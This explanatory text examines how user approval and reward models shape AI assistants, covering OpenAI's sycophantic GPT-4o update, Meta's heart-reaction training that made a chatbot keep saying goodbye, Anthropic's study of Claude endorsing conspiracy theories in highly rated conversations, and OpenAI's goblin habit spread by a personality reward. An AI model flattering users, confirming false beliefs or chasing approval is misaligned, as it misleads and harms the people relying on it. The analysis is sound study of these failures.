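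OpenAI first blamed short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it also pointed to changes in how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

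An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the thumbs reward adds 3 points. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. At 30%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points. With β at 0.1 and two answers that start out equally likely, the ideal policy goes from flattering the user 12% of the time to 88%. A developer could therefore make several small increases in the weight on user feedback without visible harm, then see a large change after one more.

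Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the actual weights or compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so the case can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from user feedback. It does fit the controlled studies in which people rated affirming answers more highly. It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was, because the first account describes it as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the second calls it an additional reward introduced with the update.

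Users' approval can also shape an assistant without serving as a reward in training. VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to new model based on user feedback* covers an August 2024 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI said users "tend to prefer" the new version, but that the company was still working out how to measure and describe the differences. Releasing whichever version users like best resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the developer chooses between whole models instead of single responses. This could favour flattery even if no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were used in training. After the 2025 update, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good.

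### Training on heart reactions

Researchers at Meta have published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to messages. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back.

Users leave a heart on only about one message in 1,000. Researchers collected a million messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a small Llama model to predict the probability of a heart from the response and up to ten turns of conversation before it. Unlike ordinary preference data, this data shows only whether a user reacted to the one response they saw.

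Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions from users | none (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
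| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between such scores have a clear meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fall of 0.25 points means raters would choose the baseline model's answer about 56% of the time.

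The models trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their answers stayed about the same length, so this isn't another case of rewarding length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!", then answered the next message in much the same way.

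The researchers found the likely reason in the training data. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Suppose the woman whose bread did not rise thanks the chatbot for its diagnosis, and it replies, "You're welcome! Happy baking, bye!" If she puts a heart on that reply, the heart is probably for the diagnosis, but in the data it counts as approval of the farewell. Training then makes farewells more common, including in conversations where the chatbot has not yet helped the user.

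Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and concluded it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data did little to correct this, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Yet the reward model predicted users' reactions extremely well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test could not show that a chatbot trained that way might learn to say goodbye.

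### Why return visits are weak evidence

Meta's researchers used return visits as a sign of long-term satisfaction. They counted a new user as returning if she was active between 8 and 14 days after her first day. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of returning, which is the difference between a 50% and a 52% chance. The same increase in the share of responses given a thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the share given a thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

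This comparison is between people rather than answers, and someone who is enthusiastic about chatbots may leave more hearts and return more often whatever the answers are like. Han and colleagues controlled for how many prompts people sent and how often they generated images on the first day, but these are crude measures of enthusiasm. The live test could have shown whether training on hearts made more people return, but the published results cover hearts and the chatbot's behaviour, not retention.

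Even if hearts did lead to more visits, a return visit isn't an endorsement of an earlier answer. The man who asked about ibuprofen might come back because the first answer was confusing, out of habit, or because he has nobody else to ask. If the answer sent him to a pharmacist who solved the problem, he might have no reason to return. He would at least have to reconsider the advice to rate it in hindsight, but he can open the app again without doing so.

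Developers may still find retention attractive because it is easy to measure and matters commercially. Han and colleagues suggest optimizing for retention and trust in future, but warn that such long-term signals are harder to predict. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that providers could constantly test new versions and instructions on groups of users and keep only the changes with satisfactory retention. It cites OpenAI's acquisition of Statsig, a company built around rapid product experiments. The post is a prediction based on incentives and doesn't show that any developer has chosen models this way.

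### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o long after OpenAI publicly explained what went wrong with the April update. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which was known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) also cites practical reasons, since some subscribers said they needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model.

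In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), they complained partly about the newer GPT-5.2's colder personality and additional guardrails. OpenAI had added these guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of social relationships that some people had formed with GPT-4o. A week before announcing the retirement, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Business customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

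OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. This figure doesn't reliably measure how many people preferred the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. The protesters don't represent ChatGPT's users either, since people who were content with the newer models had no reason to protest.

The protests show that approval of an assistant can last for months, despite public criticism of its agreeableness. The protesters wanted the version that replaced the April update or a later one, not the update itself, which had been available for only a few days. Some may have found the version they wanted better for writing fiction, while others may have missed being agreed with. The reports don't separate these groups, so they can't show how much of the attachment was well founded.

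### Highly rated conversations that may mislead people

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compares users' ratings with what happened in their conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her own values. For instance, Claude might agree that intelligence agencies were following a user, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write romantic messages that a user sent word for word.

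Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a different sample, classifying 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Thumbs-up made up 79.8% of the ratings. The table compares the flagged conversations with that average.

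| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe potential for distortion | Signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

This looks like the pattern in the hindsight experiments, where approval fell once people learned they had received bad advice. Some users had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives, then wrote that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". By contrast, people who adopted false beliefs generally kept believing them. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory the assistant had endorsed. They still rated the conversation highly afterwards, but only because they hadn't discovered the mistake.

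However, this contrast comes partly from the researchers' method. They could see only one conversation at a time, so they relied on what users wrote in it. Signs that a user had acted against their values often included an expression of regret, and people who express regret tend to give a thumbs-down. A user who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would be less likely to count as a case of distortion. Signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually go with a thumbs-up. Anthropic wrote in its summary that users tend to rate these conversations poorly when they appear to have acted on them. The data support a narrower claim, that users rate them poorly when they act and then show signs of regret.

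The higher ratings for potentially distorting conversations may also partly reflect when those conversations took place. Thumbs-up rates rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period. Suppose flagged conversations were three times as common from June 2025 as before. They would then average about 81% thumbs-up even if users in any given month liked them no better than other conversations. Comparing ratings within each month would remove this problem. The researchers did check whether topic explained the difference and found similar patterns across topics.

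The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and they may reflect a whole conversation rather than just its misleading part. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users often asked for what they got, in requests such as "tell me what to do". The researchers acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else, not only a short-term preference that people would later reject.

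The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The classifier came within one level of the human label more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that labeled every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The study is therefore better evidence that some users approve of conversations that could mislead them than of how common this is.

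### Testing a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, favours this kind of response. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message gave the assistant a chance to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. They then instructed a smaller Claude model to validate users and give them firm orders, and had it answer each conversation ten times. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce distorting answers.

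Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each of these, and another Claude model classified which ones supported the distortion. The researchers used best-of-n sampling with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They compared it with two imaginary preference models, one that always avoided distorting responses and one that always chose them.

Optimizing against the real preference model left the rate of distorting responses roughly unchanged. The model didn't show the strong preference for them that users' ratings might suggest, perhaps because it was trained for more than immediate satisfaction, but it didn't reliably discourage them either. The average could have stayed the same because the model was insensitive to distortion, or because it rewarded distorting responses in some conversations and penalized them in others.

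The test also applied only mild optimization pressure, since best-of-n with 32 responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 2.5, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. The judge was also noisy, sometimes giving different labels to responses with no apparent difference, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

One published example shows that the labels can be debatable. A tired user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to decide what she should do. In one response, the assistant tells her to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it recommends eating and then returning to the report, but says it wants to be helpful "rather than just telling you what to do" and ends by asking what sounds more doable. The judge classified the direct response as disempowering.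 The preference model gave it a score of 0.84 and the other −0.14. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap corresponds to 73% of raters choosing the direct response.

Many people would probably agree with the preference model here, because the user asked for a decision and the stakes were low. The same preference would be more worrying if she had asked whether to leave her husband. The two responses also differ in wording, detail and length, so the example can't show that the preference model rewarded the loss of autonomy. Adding or removing only the final question would be a better test.

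### How a rewarded habit spread

Rewards that developers design themselves can go wrong in similar ways. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for following a particular personality. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed some goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%.

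The habit seemed harmless until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common. OpenAI found that most of them appeared in responses to users who had selected a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses.

The instructions could explain some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would happen by chance in about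 half of the datasets. The figure is a share of datasets, not of responses, and it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the possibility that goblins merely appeared more often in high-scoring tasks, but the outputs may still differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. In Sober's terms, there was selection of goblins, but it may have been selection for playfulness. Replacing only the word "goblin" and rescoring the answer would show whether the word itself raised the score.

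The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to outputs written with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins became more common in those outputs during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without the instructions. Later training could then reinforce the habit, because developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

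OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex. This is consistent with the habit passing through the fine-tuning data, but OpenAI didn't test that by training a version without those examples.

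OpenAI doesn't say whether it used human judgments to build the Nerdy reward, so the case can't show that raters liked goblins. It does suggest one reason approval of single answers may not last. OpenAI notes that one "little goblin" could be charming. A person who meets them every day may find them irritating, even if no answer is worse than the first one she enjoyed. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't detect this repetition.

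A habit is easy to find when it involves unusual words. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it searched the data and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A habit of sounding slightly too certain could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to find because there would be no single word to search for.
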